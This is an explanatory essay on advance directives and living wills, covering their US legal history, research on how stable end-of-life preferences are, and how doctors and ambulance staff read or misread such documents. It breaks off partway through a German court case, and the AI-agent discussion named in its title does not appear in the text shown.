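# Advance directives and living wills: how written instructions fare in situations their authors did not foresee, and what this suggests for AI agents

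## What an advance directive is and what must go right for it to work

An advance directive is a statement that a person makes, while still able to decide, to govern their medical treatment when they cannot. It may give instructions, name someone to make the decisions, or do both. Americans began signing them in large numbers in the 1970s, mostly because they feared a long death on machines, and every US state now recognises them in law, as Alan Meisel noted in *End-of-Life Care* (2008).

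Suppose a woman of 62 signs a standard form refusing life support if she becomes terminally ill. Twelve years later, an ambulance brings her to hospital, unconscious, with severe pneumonia. Without a ventilator, a machine that breathes for the patient, she will die within hours. With one, she may be home in a month, survive but be too weak to live alone, or die after weeks in intensive care. The doctors cannot yet tell which. She probably did not have pneumonia in mind when she signed the form, which is now in a desk drawer. Even if her son finds it and drives it to the hospital, someone there has to decide whether a woman with a treatable infection counts as terminally ill.

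Her form is a living will, which states which treatments the signer wants or refuses, usually in circumstances such as terminal illness. The other kind of directive appoints a person, called a proxy, to decide for the patient. Its usual legal form is the durable power of attorney for health care, "durable" because it remains in force after the signer loses the ability to decide. Many people sign both. KFF Health News' *Many Still Sidestep End-Of-Life Care Planning, Study Finds* describes a man named Morrison who had his lawyer draw up one document on ventilators and feeding tubes and another naming a friend to decide for him.

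Either document normally takes effect only when the patient lacks decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it must be made. Capacity depends on the decision, so a patient may be able to say whom she trusts but unable to weigh the risks of an operation. Incapacity is common. The National Academies' *Clinician-Patient Communication and Advance Care Planning* gives an estimate that 40 percent of adult medical inpatients lack capacity. In one study of people who died at 60 or older and faced treatment decisions in their last days, 70 percent could not take part in those decisions.

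Someone else must then decide, and whoever does so is called a surrogate. A proxy is a surrogate whom the patient chose (the National Academies prefer the term "health care agent"). If there is no proxy, close relatives usually step in. Two standards guide surrogates. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. Under best interests, the surrogate chooses what is best for the patient, chiefly when nobody knows what the patient wanted. The two standards can conflict. The woman's son may believe that a good chance of recovery is worth a month in intensive care, but also that his mother would have refused to spend a month there.

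### How the documents came about

American law has long let conscious patients refuse treatment, because doctors need consent to treat them, but an unconscious patient cannot refuse. In *Due Process of Euthanasia* (1969), the Chicago lawyer Luis Kutner proposed that people write down, while well, how far they consented to treatment if they later became unable to answer. He called this document a "living will". Several hundred thousand Americans had signed such documents by 1977, although no law yet gave them any force.

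Karen Ann Quinlan, a young New Jersey woman, had left no written instructions when she stopped breathing for at least two periods of fifteen minutes in April 1975. She never regained awareness. Her father asked a court to let him have her respirator turned off. Her doctor had refused because she was not brain-dead and he believed that medical standards required him to continue. Witnesses recalled her saying, about other people who were dying, that she would not want to be kept alive by extraordinary means. In *In Re Quinlan* (1976), the New Jersey Supreme Court gave those remarks little weight, calling them "remote and impersonal". It ruled for her father on the basis of a right of privacy that grows stronger as treatment becomes more invasive and the prognosis worsens. According to the Center for Practical Bioethics' *Case Study*, the new doctor was to seek the agreement of the guardian,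 the family and a hospital ethics committee, and nobody would face criminal or civil liability for her death.

Six months later California passed the Natural Death Act, the country's first statute on written refusals. Doctors did not know whether they could lawfully stop life support, even for a patient who had clearly asked them to, so the Act protected those who complied. The Act was very narrow. Winslade (1977) explained in *Thoughts on Technology and Death* that a directive bound the doctor only if the patient had signed it, or signed it again, at least 14 days after two physicians certified a terminal condition. A directive signed earlier was only evidence for the doctor to weigh with other factors. Death also had to be imminent whether or not treatment continued, and the directive lapsed after five years.

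The legislators in effect dealt with unforeseen situations by excluding them. A patient could bind a doctor only after learning what she was dying of, which left out everyone who, like Quinlan, collapsed without warning. The woman with pneumonia would have met none of the Act's conditions. Winslade suggested that an accurate title would have referred to refusing useless treatment in "certain limited circumstances", and he thought the Act's main value, for the time being, was symbolic. California later extended it to cover permanent unconsciousness, and the California Legislature's *AB 891* (1999) created a new health care decisions law, effective July 2000.

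Quinlan's family won without a document, but Nancy Cruzan's family, in Missouri, lost because she had not left one. Cruzan's car overturned in January 1983, her brain went without oxygen for an estimated 12 to 14 minutes, and she survived in a vegetative state with a feeding tube. When her parents asked the hospital to stop the feeding, the staff refused to do so without court approval. A trial judge sided with the parents, relying on a "somewhat serious conversation" in which Cruzan, at 25, had told a housemate that she would not want to live unless she could live at least halfway normally. Missouri's highest court reversed that ruling, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the reversal in *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990).

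The Court held that the federal Constitution lets a state require "clear and convincing" evidence of the patient's own wishes and does not oblige it to accept the family's substituted judgment instead. Its main reason was that a mistaken decision to continue treatment may still be corrected, while a mistaken decision to withdraw it cannot. Cruzan's remarks fell short partly because she had talked about not living as a "vegetable" but had never mentioned withdrawing treatment, or food and water. In a separate opinion, Justice O'Connor pointed out that few people leave explicit instructions, citing a 1988 survey in which 15 percent had filled out a living will. She suggested that states might have a constitutional duty to honour a proxy whom the patient had appointed.

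Later that year, Congress tried to address the shortage of documents with the Patient Self-Determination Act of 1990. It requires health care facilities that receive money from Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, to ask patients whether they have an advance directive, give them information about directives, and put any directive in the medical record. The Act was based on the idea that people lacked living wills because nobody had told them about the documents.

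### Five conditions

By 2004 living wills had the backing of legislatures, courts and the American Medical Association. The psychologist Angela Fagerlin and the law professor Carl Schneider then asked what would have to be true for them to work. Fagerlin and Schneider (2004), in *Enough*, named five conditions:

1. People must have living wills.
2. They must decide what treatment they would want if they lost capacity.
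3. They must state that preference accurately and clearly.
4. The document must reach the people who are making the decisions.
5. Those people must understand its instructions and heed them.

The fifth condition requires somebody to judge whether the patient has lost capacity, whether the situation described in the living will has arrived, and what the document then requires. In the pneumonia case, the first judgment is easy. The son and the doctors get stuck on the second, partly because of what happened at conditions two and three twelve years earlier, when the woman thought about dying of cancer and signed a sentence about terminal illness.

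An advance directive works only if all five conditions hold. A clear document does nothing if it is locked in a drawer, and neither does a prompt one that says nothing definite. If each condition held in 80 percent of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. At 90 percent each, all five would hold in about 59 percent. Real failures are not independent, since someone who has thought hard about her wishes is also more likely to write them clearly and tell her son where the form is. The calculation also leaves out cases in which a good doctor or a perceptive relative may arrive at the patient's wish without the document. Even so, making one condition more likely to hold helps much less than its promoters tend to expect.

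Fagerlin and Schneider reviewed the research on each of the five conditions and called them "unmet and largely unmeetable". They wrote, "The living will has failed, and it is time to say so." They thought the fourth condition would be the easiest to fix, but only at unreasonable expense. They wanted to end programmes that press everyone to sign a living will, and they wanted Congress to repeal the Patient Self-Determination Act, which by one estimate had cost American hospitals more than $100 million just to put in place.

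This claim about public policy is narrower than Fagerlin and Schneider's rhetoric suggests. They did not propose abolishing living wills, and they could imagine recommending one to a patient whose medical situation is plain, whose crisis is close, and who has strong, specific wishes and particular reasons for prescribing her own care. Unlike the woman at 62, a man in the last months of a known lung disease who is certain that he does not want a ventilator has little left to foresee.

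They also accepted durable powers of attorney. To appoint someone, the patient makes only a few familiar choices, and the process costs little and fits what families do anyway. Most importantly, the proxy will know things at the bedside that the patient could not have known in advance. The argument is sensible, but they demanded much less evidence for it than for living wills. They wrote that powers of attorney "probably" improve decisions, but in one study they cited, someone other than the patient's appointee made the decisions in 30 of 39 cases.

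Later assessments have also found that living wills often fail, but their recommendations are milder. The National Academies' committee judged the legal approach "disappointingly ineffective" and put more hope in advance care planning, a continuing conversation about values and goals that may or may not end in a document. Meisel complained that directives tend to be either too general or too specific to settle the question at hand, but still thought it better to have one than not. That view is compatible with most of what Fagerlin and Schneider argued, because a form that takes one person an hour can be worth signing even if a national campaign to get everyone to sign it is a waste of money.

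### What counts as success

Saying that a directive "worked" can mean that the doctors followed it, that the patient got the care she would actually have wanted, or that it spared her family distress. A directive can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. Suppose the doctors read "terminally ill" broadly and withhold the ventilator. They have followed the form, on one reading of it, but if the woman would gladly have put up with two weeks on a machine for a fair chance of going home, they have gone against her wishes. Or suppose the son never finds the form but guesses correctly what she would want, so that she gets her wish without any help from the document.

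The comfort a living will gives people is not a reliable sign that it will work. In the research that Fagerlin and Schneider reviewed, people with living wills grew more confident that their surrogates would understand their preferences, and the surrogates agreed. One study also found less stress among relatives who had recently withdrawn life support when the patient had left a living will, which is a real benefit. But the added confidence appeared to be unrelated to how accurately surrogates judged what the patient wanted. Fagerlin and Schneider found it ironic to defend a tool for autonomy on the ground that it "deceives them into confidence".

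Their own preferred test, under which a living will fails if it does not affect treatment, has a weakness too. A patient who asks in writing for what her doctors would have done anyway gets her wish, even though the document changed nothing. Average figures for tests, costs or days in intensive care can also stay level while directives lead to more treatment for some patients and less for others. The most important measure is whether treatment matches what the patient actually wants, but this is also the hardest to check, because by the time the directive applies she can no longer say what she wants.

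### How many people have one

The first condition is that people write a directive, and most Americans have not. Fagerlin and Schneider put the share with a living will at roughly 18 percent, even after decades of encouragement. They did not think ignorance explained the low rate. In one study of dialysis patients, every patient thought a living will was a good idea, but only 35 percent had one. Many people would rather leave the decision to others. In two large studies of hospital patients, HELP and SUPPORT, 71 and 78 percent preferred that their family and physician make the final decision about resuscitation.

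The numbers have since risen. *Experiences with estate planning and discussing end-of-life preferences* (Lin and Horowitz, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 8,750 US adults from September 2025, in which 31 percent said they had a living will or advance directive. Whether someone has one depends mostly on age.

| Group | Share with a living will or advance directive |
|---|---|
| All adults | 31% |
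| In their 60s | 44% |
| In their 70s | 64% |
| 80 and older | about 80% |

The share of people with a directive also differs by income. Among people aged 70 and over, 78 percent of those with upper incomes had one, compared with 59 percent of those with lower incomes.

The claim that most Americans lack a living will is therefore no longer true of the age groups most likely to need one, or is much less clearly true than it was in 2004. The comparison is loose because Pew asked about advance directives in general, so someone who had only appointed a proxy could truthfully answer yes. Illness seems to prompt fewer people to prepare a directive than age does. KFF Health News reported that people with chronic conditions were only slightly more likely than others to have one. Pew also asked whether people had created a document, so its results don't show what they wrote in it or whether anyone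 else could find it.

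## Working out in advance what one will want

A hospital patient who refuses a ventilator knows what illness she has, and her doctor can tell her roughly what the machine would do for her. The woman with pneumonia had none of this information when she signed her form at 62. She had to imagine an illness, guess how its treatment would turn out, and predict how she would feel about the result when she was older. Fagerlin and Schneider's second condition, that people decide what treatment they would want, therefore requires a prediction. They pointed out that patients find it hard to decide even about illnesses they already have.

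A person writing an advance directive could wrongly predict what she will want because she does not understand the treatments, because the form's wording influences her answers, or because she misjudges how she would adapt to being ill. Even if she avoids these mistakes, she could change her mind later.

### Unfamiliar treatments

Many people who ask for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the attempt to restart a stopped heart, think it works much better than it does. *The influence of the probability of survival on patients' preferences* (1994) reports interviews with 287 patients aged 60 or over at a geriatrics practice in Denver. When asked about a cardiac arrest during an acute illness, 41 percent wanted CPR. After the interviewers told them that 10 to 17 percent of such patients survive to leave hospital, only 22 percent did. For a chronic illness with less than a year to live, the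 share fell from 11 percent to 5. If these patients had signed living wills before the interview, many would have requested a treatment that they would turn down once they knew the survival rate.

Many people also do not know the law. In a survey that Fagerlin and Schneider cite, only 46 percent of Oregon residents knew that a patient may legally have life-sustaining treatment withdrawn, even though the state had held two referendums on assisted suicide. People who had been seriously ill or had written a directive knew no more than others. Doctors must obtain informed consent even for a flu shot, but anyone can sign a living will without talking to a doctor. Those who do talk to one may not learn much about the difficult cases. In one study, doctors described either dire situations in which few people would want treatment or situations in which treatment would bring recovery, rather than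 situations with an uncertain outcome, like the woman's pneumonia.

Better conversations help, but many patients forget them. Bissmann, Zumbrunn and colleagues (2026), in *Does Checklist-Guided Shared Decision Making Have a Sustained Effect on Code Status*, followed up a trial in six Swiss hospitals in which some junior doctors had used a checklist, photographs and a graph of survival rates to discuss resuscitation with their patients. About three years later, the researchers reached 669 patients by telephone. Only 35 percent remembered the discussion, and those who had been through the checklist knew no more about resuscitation than the rest. Yet in hospital records for all 1,340 survivors, 36 percent of the checklist patients were still listed as refusing resuscitation, compared with 30 percent of the others. People write decisions down partly so that they last after the reasons are forgotten,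 but a patient who has forgotten why she refused CPR will find it hard to notice when her reason no longer applies.

### Answers that depend on the question

Fagerlin and Schneider report a study in which researchers gave 201 elderly people the same medical case but described the intervention in different ways. Participants chose the intervention 12 percent of the time when the description was negative, 18 percent when it used wording from an advance directive already in use, and 30 percent when it was positive. About 77 percent changed their minds at least once when only the description had changed.

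The Denver patients changed their answers because they had learned something, whereas the people in the framing study had no new information about the case. Many of them probably had no settled preference and formed one from the wording they were shown. The person who drafts a form therefore influences the answers. In other experiments, answers also shifted when people were given success rates instead of failure rates, or were told about the long-term consequences before the short-term ones.

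The effect of framing has limits. People turned the intervention down at least 70 percent of the time under every wording, so the wording was unlikely to change a firm refuser's answer. Framing does the most harm to people who are close to undecided, and a form with only "yes" and "no" boxes gives them no way to show that they are. It also makes research on preferences harder to interpret. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* found that about half of patients were interested in life-sustaining treatment, but warns that the wording of the questions varied between studies.

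### Imagining oneself ill

Even a well-informed person may want something different once the event arrives. A study that Fagerlin and Schneider call famous followed eighteen women from a natural-childbirth class. Before labour, their preferences about anaesthesia and pain were fairly stable. At the start of active labour they shifted towards avoiding pain, and this preference lasted through the last phase before delivery. After the birth they shifted back and wanted to avoid anaesthesia when they had their next child.

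Ignorance of labour cannot explain why the women's preferences shifted back, because by then they knew what it felt like. The sample was only eighteen women who had signed up for natural childbirth, so it is hardly representative, but it raises the question of which preference an anaesthetist should follow. In practice the anaesthetist asks the woman in labour, but a doctor reading a living will cannot ask the patient and has only the equivalent of what the woman said before labour began.

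Illness can have the same temporary effect. In another study that Fagerlin and Schneider cite, people's desire for life-sustaining treatment fell significantly after a hospital stay, then returned almost to its original level within three to six months. Among terminally ill cancer patients, even the will to live was highly unstable.

The gap between forecast and experience lasts longer with disability. People living with a serious condition often rate their lives higher than healthy people expect they would in the same condition, which is called the disability paradox. Healthy people may therefore refuse treatment in a living will because they fear surviving disabled, and then find life worth having once they are disabled. The writer Wilfrid Sheed, who had both polio and cancer, put it this way: "you'd be amazed at how little you're willing to settle for." The Hospitalist's *Uncertain Prognosis*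 (2006) describes a study in which patients grew more willing, with each month of participation, to accept treatment that would leave them with a mild or severe disability. More than half had living wills, and those patients were more likely than the others to prefer death to disability.

People disagree about what the paradox shows. One explanation is that healthy people forecast wrongly because they picture the wheelchair and leave out the rest of the day, including friends, meals and television. If so, meeting people who live with the condition should help them forecast more accurately before they sign a directive.

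Another explanation is adaptation. A healthy person may correctly predict how terrible the first months would be but misjudge the second year, by which time she has learned new skills and grieved for what she lost. A directive could allow time for this, perhaps by accepting treatment for a trial period before any decision to stop.

A person's values may also change after she writes a directive. Suppose a keen runner writes at 40 that she would not want to live without the use of her legs. Years later she is paralysed, but she no longer cares much about running and cares a great deal about her grandchildren. Her instruction was not a mistake, because it followed from the values she held at the time, and more information would not have changed it. Whether those values should still govern her care is a moral question, and it is hardest when dementia causes the change.

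The monthly rise in acceptance fits both adaptation and changed values, so it cannot show which explanation is right. Sceptics can also argue that a patient who calls her life "good" after a stroke may be comparing herself with other stroke patients. The high ratings behind the paradox come only from people who are able to give ratings. They are a reason to doubt a refusal of life in a wheelchair, but they hardly bear on a refusal of life in permanent unconsciousness, to which nobody can adapt.

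People can also come to want less treatment over time. Rosenfeld, Wenger and Kagawa-Singer (2000), in *End-Of-Life Decision Making*, interviewed 21 people in Los Angeles whose average age was 83. An 89-year-old woman told them that between 60 and 70 you expect another 20 or 30 years and want to do everything to get them, but that close to 90 it matters less. Her wishes had changed because she had grown older, not because she had misjudged anything in her sixties. Since adaptation can make people want more treatment than they predicted, and age can make them want less, a doctor cannot correct for the errors in old directives by always assuming that patients now want more treatment, or always assuming that they want less.

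### How often people change their answers

Researchers usually measure stability by asking people the same questions twice, months or years apart, and counting the answers that stay the same. A meta-analysis of eleven such studies found that preferences for life-sustaining treatment were 71 percent stable, with a range of 57 to 89 percent. Fagerlin and Schneider, who took these figures from a then unpublished manuscript, concluded that almost a third of preferences changed over periods as short as two years.

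Ten years later, Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found 24 studies with usable figures. In 17 of them, more than 70 percent of preferences were stable. That is close to the earlier result, though the conclusion sounds more favourable. They did not calculate an average because the studies differed too much in their questions, intervals and definitions of stability. The single figure of 71 percent probably deserves the same caution.

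The newest review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), is much less reassuring. It covered 25 studies published after 2014, with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, more than half of the patients changed a goal or preference at least once. Among the 15 better studies, the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional interview.

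Much of the disagreement comes from what the reviewers counted. Murali and colleagues counted patients who had ever changed their answer, and took the highest figure when a study gave several. A patient who wavers once in seven interviews therefore counts as unstable. Suppose 15 percent of patients change their answer between one interview and the next. A study with two interviews will report 15 percent as unstable, while one with seven will report about 62 percent (1 − 0.85⁶), although the patients are equally changeable in both. But a study with only two interviews misses everybody who changes and changes back between them, as the women in labour did. For a directive, the useful figure is the chance that the written answer matches the patient's view on the day somebody needs it, and the older figures of around 70 percent or a little more are the better guide to that.

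Even those figures measure only whether people give consistent answers about a hypothetical illness, which is easier than correctly predicting what they will want when they are ill. A person who gives the same answer at 70 and 72 may be wrong both times, for instance because she still thinks CPR usually works. Studies of this kind therefore cannot show how often such predictions come true.

### Who changes least

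Defenders of directives can reply that an average doesn't show which people's wishes hold steady. Auriemma and colleagues found that preferences were more stable among hospital patients and seriously ill outpatients than among older people without serious illness. Preferences were also more stable among people with more education and among those who had taken part in advance care planning. Knowing what the treatments involve may also make preferences more stable. Medical Xpress' *End-of-life preferences appear to remain stable as health declines* (2008) describes a study of 818 physicians, average age 69, whose preferences appeared to stay the same as their health worsened.

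The benefit of planning is now in doubt. Murali and colleagues found no clear evidence that it made the wishes of seriously ill patients more stable, and in one study patients who already had a plan were more likely to change where they wanted to die. Planning may just attract people who have already made up their minds. Patients with no clear preference at the start were the most likely to change, which suggests that a directive should leave open any question its author cannot answer.

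Choices to refuse treatment also tend to last longer than choices to receive it, according to Auriemma and colleagues. The best support comes from *National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time*, by Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, which used a national survey of older Americans. In 2012 and again in 2018, respondents said whether they would accept life-prolonging treatment if they were seriously ill, near the end of life, and either in severe pain or severely disabled. Just over 600 people answered each question both times. Of those who had rejected treatment in 2012, 92 percent gave the same answer in 2018 for disability and 86 percent for pain, according to Physician's Weekly. A smaller Spanish study, *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013), found that 86 percent of 85 older people kept their preferences over 18 months.

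The Swiss hospital records show the opposite pattern. Bissmann and colleagues found that 97 patients had changed from refusing resuscitation to accepting it, and 66 from accepting to refusing. Because far fewer patients had initially refused, these were about 20 percent of the refusers and 8 percent of the accepters. Some of these reversals may be clerical, if a doctor readmitted a patient without asking and recorded the usual default. But these are real records of the kind that staff act on, so it is unsafe to assume that a refusal needs no review.

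People revise their documents less often than researchers find that their wishes change. Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu (2021), in *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment*, studied 5,646 older Americans who had reported twice whether their living wills limited treatment. Over eight years, 700 (12 percent) switched. Some of the others will have kept the same wishes. But people have trouble noticing that their own views have shifted, as Fagerlin and Schneider reported, and someone who has not noticed has no reason to revise the document.

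### Treatments, outcomes or values

Someone writing a directive has to choose what to specify. She can name treatments she does not want, such as a ventilator. She can describe outcomes she would not accept, such as never living at home again. Or she can state what she values, such as independence over a longer life.

Treatments are the easiest to name, but people rarely care about the treatments themselves. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that their interviewees judged a treatment by the life it would return them to. An 86-year-old man had signed a living will refusing "artificial" means, yet he said he would accept a ventilator for a reversible pneumonia because he would return to how he had been. A man of 92 would have withheld even antibiotics from his wife, who had severe Alzheimer's disease. *Advance directives for medical care* (1991) reports the same pattern on a larger scale, in a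 survey of 405 Boston outpatients. They refused treatment in 57 percent of their answers about a coma with some chance of recovery and in 87 percent of those about dementia with a terminal illness, but the specific treatment made little difference to their answers.

In one study, judgements about outcomes were no steadier than the treatment choices in the meta-analysis, even though they lie closer to what people want. Lockhart, Ditto, Danks and colleagues (2001), in *The stability of older adults' judgments of fates better and worse than death*, questioned 50 older people twice, 5 to 16 months apart. For five of seven conditions, about 30 percent changed their view of whether they would want to live. In four of the most severe, including coma and the loss of reason or memory, between a quarter and a third of those who had called the condition worse than death later called it better than death.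 The researchers suggested updating directives when patients enter hospital, which would catch some changes but would also mean asking people around the time when illness may have temporarily lowered their wish for treatment.

Broad values have the highest stability figures. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people (82 at the start) for 24 weeks and asked them three times how important six aims were to them. Quality of life, independence, comfort, support for those close to them and staying out of hospital each received stable ratings from at least 80 percent, with comfort the highest at 86 percent. Only 61 percent gave a stable rating to extending life.

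Some of that steadiness would be expected by chance, because nearly everyone wants to be comfortable. When 85 percent of a group call an aim important each time, about 62 percent would give the same answer three times running by chance alone. For an aim that 40 percent call important, as with extending life, the figure is 28 percent. The least steady aim is also the one that matters most to a decision about a ventilator. Murali and colleagues found that goals such as living longer or living comfortably were no steadier than preferences about particular treatments. There is also less research on goals. In *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025) counted 48 measures of preference across 39 studies, of which 26 concerned treatments and only four concerned general goals of care.

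On this evidence, values such as comfort and independence change least, but they leave the most for somebody else to work out. If the woman with pneumonia had written at 62 that living on her own mattered most to her, she would probably still have agreed at 74. Her doctors would have known which outcome to ask about, but not how great a risk of losing her independence she would accept for a chance of going home.

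## Putting the wishes into words

Fagerlin and Schneider's third condition is that a person who knows what she wants must put it into words. A doctor who has never met her must be able to act on those words years later, perhaps with only minutes to decide. Most people sign a printed form rather than write their own instructions, and many could not explain afterwards what is in it. When Schneider asked people what their living wills said, the most common answer, in full, was "It says I don't want to be a vegetable."

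### Three generations of forms

The first living wills were short and general. In a typical one, the signer asked doctors not to use "heroic measures" once there was no reasonable hope of recovery. This wording covers any illness and is quick to sign, but two doctors can disagree about whether a week on a ventilator is heroic, or how small the chance of recovery must be before hope is unreasonable.

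Drafters responded with detailed questionnaires. The best known is the Medical Directive, which the physicians Linda and Ezekiel Emanuel designed as a grid. The signer imagines four situations and marks, for each one, which of a list of treatments she would want. The Boston survey in *Advance directives for medical care* tested this form, and the outpatients refused treatment at these rates:

| Situation | Share of answers refusing treatment |
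|---|---|
| Coma with a chance of recovery | 57% |
| Dementia | 79% |
| Persistent vegetative state | 85% |
| Dementia with a terminal illness | 87% |

If a patient in a vegetative state ticked the box refusing a ventilator in that situation, her doctor has an answer that the general form could not have provided. But the signer must answer many more questions. Half of the participants finished within 14 minutes, or about three and a half minutes per situation, which is not long to decide whether one would want to be kept alive with dementia.

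The grid's four situations also leave gaps. The woman with pneumonia fits none of them. The nearest is coma with a chance of recovery, but if she had refused treatment there, she might have been thinking of brain damage rather than a lung infection. The Boston answers also varied so little by treatment that many people could probably have conveyed nearly as much by answering once for each situation.

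A more detailed form does not remove the drafter's influence either. *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* describes an experiment in which 132 seriously ill patients received one of three forms at random. One had comfort care already ticked, another had life-extending care ticked, and the third had nothing ticked. Most patients preferred comfort care, but the pre-ticked options still shifted patients' choices.

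The third generation was the values history, in which the signer describes her general beliefs about life and illness. She doesn't have to guess whether she would want a ventilator, but others have to work out what her beliefs imply for her treatment. Fagerlin and Schneider doubted that patients would finish such long documents. They also thought the resulting platitudes would settle nothing, and quoted Justice Holmes's statement that "general propositions do not decide concrete cases."

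Their evidence against values histories is weaker than their tone suggests. In the one trial they cite that compared formats, older patients completed either a living will about diseases and treatments or one about values. Relatives who read the document predicted the patient's choices no better than relatives who had none, whichever format the patient had used, so the values format did no worse than the detailed one.

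### What was in the hospital files

Forms can be better than the ones people use. In *Do advance directives provide instructions that direct care?*, Teno, Licks and colleagues (1997) examined every directive in the medical records of the seriously ill patients in the SUPPORT trial at five American teaching hospitals, to see how many contained something a doctor could act on.

| What the researchers counted | Number |
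|---|---|
| Patients | 4,804 |
| Patients with a directive in the record | 569 |
| Directives from those patients | 688 |
| Directives with instructions beyond naming a proxy or a standard living will | 90 |
| Directives with specific instructions on life-sustaining treatment | 36 |
| Directives refusing such treatment in the patient's current situation | 22 |
| Patients whose care matched that refusal | 9 |

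Of the 4,804 patients, all but 569 had no directive or had one that nobody had put in the file, so that drop has nothing to do with wording. The drop from 688 documents to 22 is mostly about content, but it makes the documents look worse than they were. Two-thirds were powers of attorney, which serve their purpose by naming someone. Another 31 percent were standard living wills or similar printed statements, which contain instructions, though only general ones.

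The last step is the least certain. Care matched the refusal for 9 of 22 patients, or 41 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 61 percent. In two cases the patient may have changed the instruction after talking to staff. The audit is much stronger evidence that specific instructions were rare than that doctors ignored them.

### Different readings of the same page

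Doctors follow detailed wording more closely than general wording, at least when answering surveys. *Advance directives. Effect of type of directive on physicians' therapeutic decisions* (1993) reports three postal surveys of the 444 doctors in the department of medicine at a university hospital in Los Angeles. Each survey described patients with a different type of directive and asked which of 12 treatments the doctors would withhold.

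| Type of directive | Average share of treatments withheld | Doctors who would withhold CPR |
|---|---|---|
| General statement | 55% | 73% |
| Specific treatments | 71% | 84% |
| Specific treatments, plus a proxy and an earlier talk with the doctor | 83% | 100% |

The last row combines three changes, so it cannot show the effect of the wording alone. Even under this fullest directive, the doctors were more willing to honor some refusals than others. All of them would withhold CPR and 98 percent would withhold a ventilator, but 82 percent would withhold intravenous fluids, 80 percent antibiotics, 70 percent simple tests and 13 percent pain medication.

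Fagerlin and Schneider cite this spread as a sign that doctors interpret directives according to their own preferences. Some of the variation is reasonable, since hardly anyone who refuses life support means to refuse pain relief. The worrying figures are in the middle of the range. Given the same directive, four in five doctors would withhold antibiotics and one in five would give them, so a patient's treatment for pneumonia could depend on who was on duty.

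A cruder misreading is to treat a living will as a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order. A DNR order is a doctor's instruction, effective immediately, not to attempt CPR if the patient's heart or breathing stops. It does not rule out other treatment. A living will usually applies only when the patient is in the condition it describes. The emergency physician Ferdinando Mirarchi has studied this confusion in a series of surveys called TRIAD (The Realistic Interpretation of Advance Directives).

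In the second survey, *TRIAD II*, Mirarchi, Kalantzis and colleagues (2009) showed a living will to 127 ambulance staff. Ninety percent concluded that the patient was DNR, and 92 percent understood DNR to mean comfort or end-of-life care. Someone who makes both mistakes reads a conditional refusal as taking effect immediately, and then reads a refusal of CPR as a refusal of nearly all treatment. Hospital doctors did little better. In the third survey, which drew 768 responses from teaching institutions in 34 states, 78 percent of physicians misread living wills as DNR orders, according to *Clearing up confusion on advance directives* (2012). Many had received training on directives, but ACEP Now reports that it made no difference.

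It did help when Mirarchi and colleagues added a line giving the patient's present status as "full code", meaning that staff should attempt resuscitation. The share of ambulance staff who would put in a breathing tube in one case rose from 15 to 56 percent. In two other cases, the share who would use a defibrillator, which shocks the heart back into rhythm, rose from 40 to 59 percent and from 36 to 65 percent. Living wills cover future care, but their readers evidently also need to know what to do now. Even with the extra line, at least a third of the staff in each case would have withheld the treatment.

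Better wording helps only if clinicians read it. KFF Health News' *That 'Living Will' You Signed?* describes a 78-year-old man who arrived unconscious at an emergency room in Alabama. A nurse told the doctor not to resuscitate him because he had a living will. The doctor checked the document, which read "Do everything possible", and revived him. He had a urinary tract infection and recovered within days. Medical Futility's *Widower Regrets Not Having Advance Directive Handy at Hospital* (2020) recounts the case of a woman who remained in cardiac and respiratory distress because clinicians mistook her living will for a DNR order. The living will applied only if she was "terminally ill or permanently unconscious", and she was neither.

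Surveys about imaginary patients probably exaggerate how often this happens in ordinary care. *Understanding Living Wills* (Sexton, 2003) summarises a study of 151 hospital patients whose directives refused CPR or a breathing tube in "terminal conditions". The patients, their own doctors and their relatives agreed more than 87 percent of the time about what this meant. But seven doctors would never have used either treatment on a patient with a living will, though three of their patients wanted both if they had a chance of recovering.

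Reports of actual errors also show the opposite pattern from the surveys. Health care facilities in Pennsylvania reported nearly 100 mix-ups about resuscitation status in 2016, according to KFF Health News. Staff had resuscitated 29 patients against their wishes and failed to resuscitate two who wanted it, and the rest were near misses. The count is almost certainly too low, and it may underrepresent failures to resuscitate, because patients who die without the CPR they wanted cannot complain as survivors of unwanted CPR can.

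Even when doctors have time to read a directive, they disagree about whether its conditions are met. Leder, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Attending ICU Physicians And Residents Do Not Agree About The Applicability*, gave intensive-care doctors in Jena the exact wording of their own patients' directives and asked whether it matched the patient's condition. Both a senior and a junior doctor answered for 39 directives. The doctors considered 17 of these applicable, but the senior and junior doctors agreed in only six cases. Their agreement scored 0.13 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

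The same conditions look clearer in hindsight. *Translation of patients' advance directives in intensive care units* (Baumann, Kruse and colleagues, 2023) describes a German study in which clinicians judged half of the directives applicable, while reviewers who later read the records judged 89 percent applicable. All of the patients had died, so the reviewers knew the outcome that the clinicians had been trying to predict.

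### How specific a directive must be to bind in Germany

German law makes a written directive binding if it fits the patient's situation, so the courts have had to decide how precise the text must be. The Federal Court of Justice, or BGH, took up the question in the BGH's *XII ZB 61/16* (2016). The patient had suffered a stroke in November 2011 and had been on a feeding tube ever since. Her directive, which she had re-signed earlier that same month, refused "life-prolonging measures" in any of four situations:

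- she was unavoidably dying;
- she had no prospect of regaining consciousness;
- she had severe permanent brain damage;
- her vital functions had failed permanently and beyond treatment.

One of her daughters, who was her proxy, agreed with the family doctor that this did not call for ending tube feeding. Her two other daughters disagreed, and a regional court sided with them because the brain damage was permanent.

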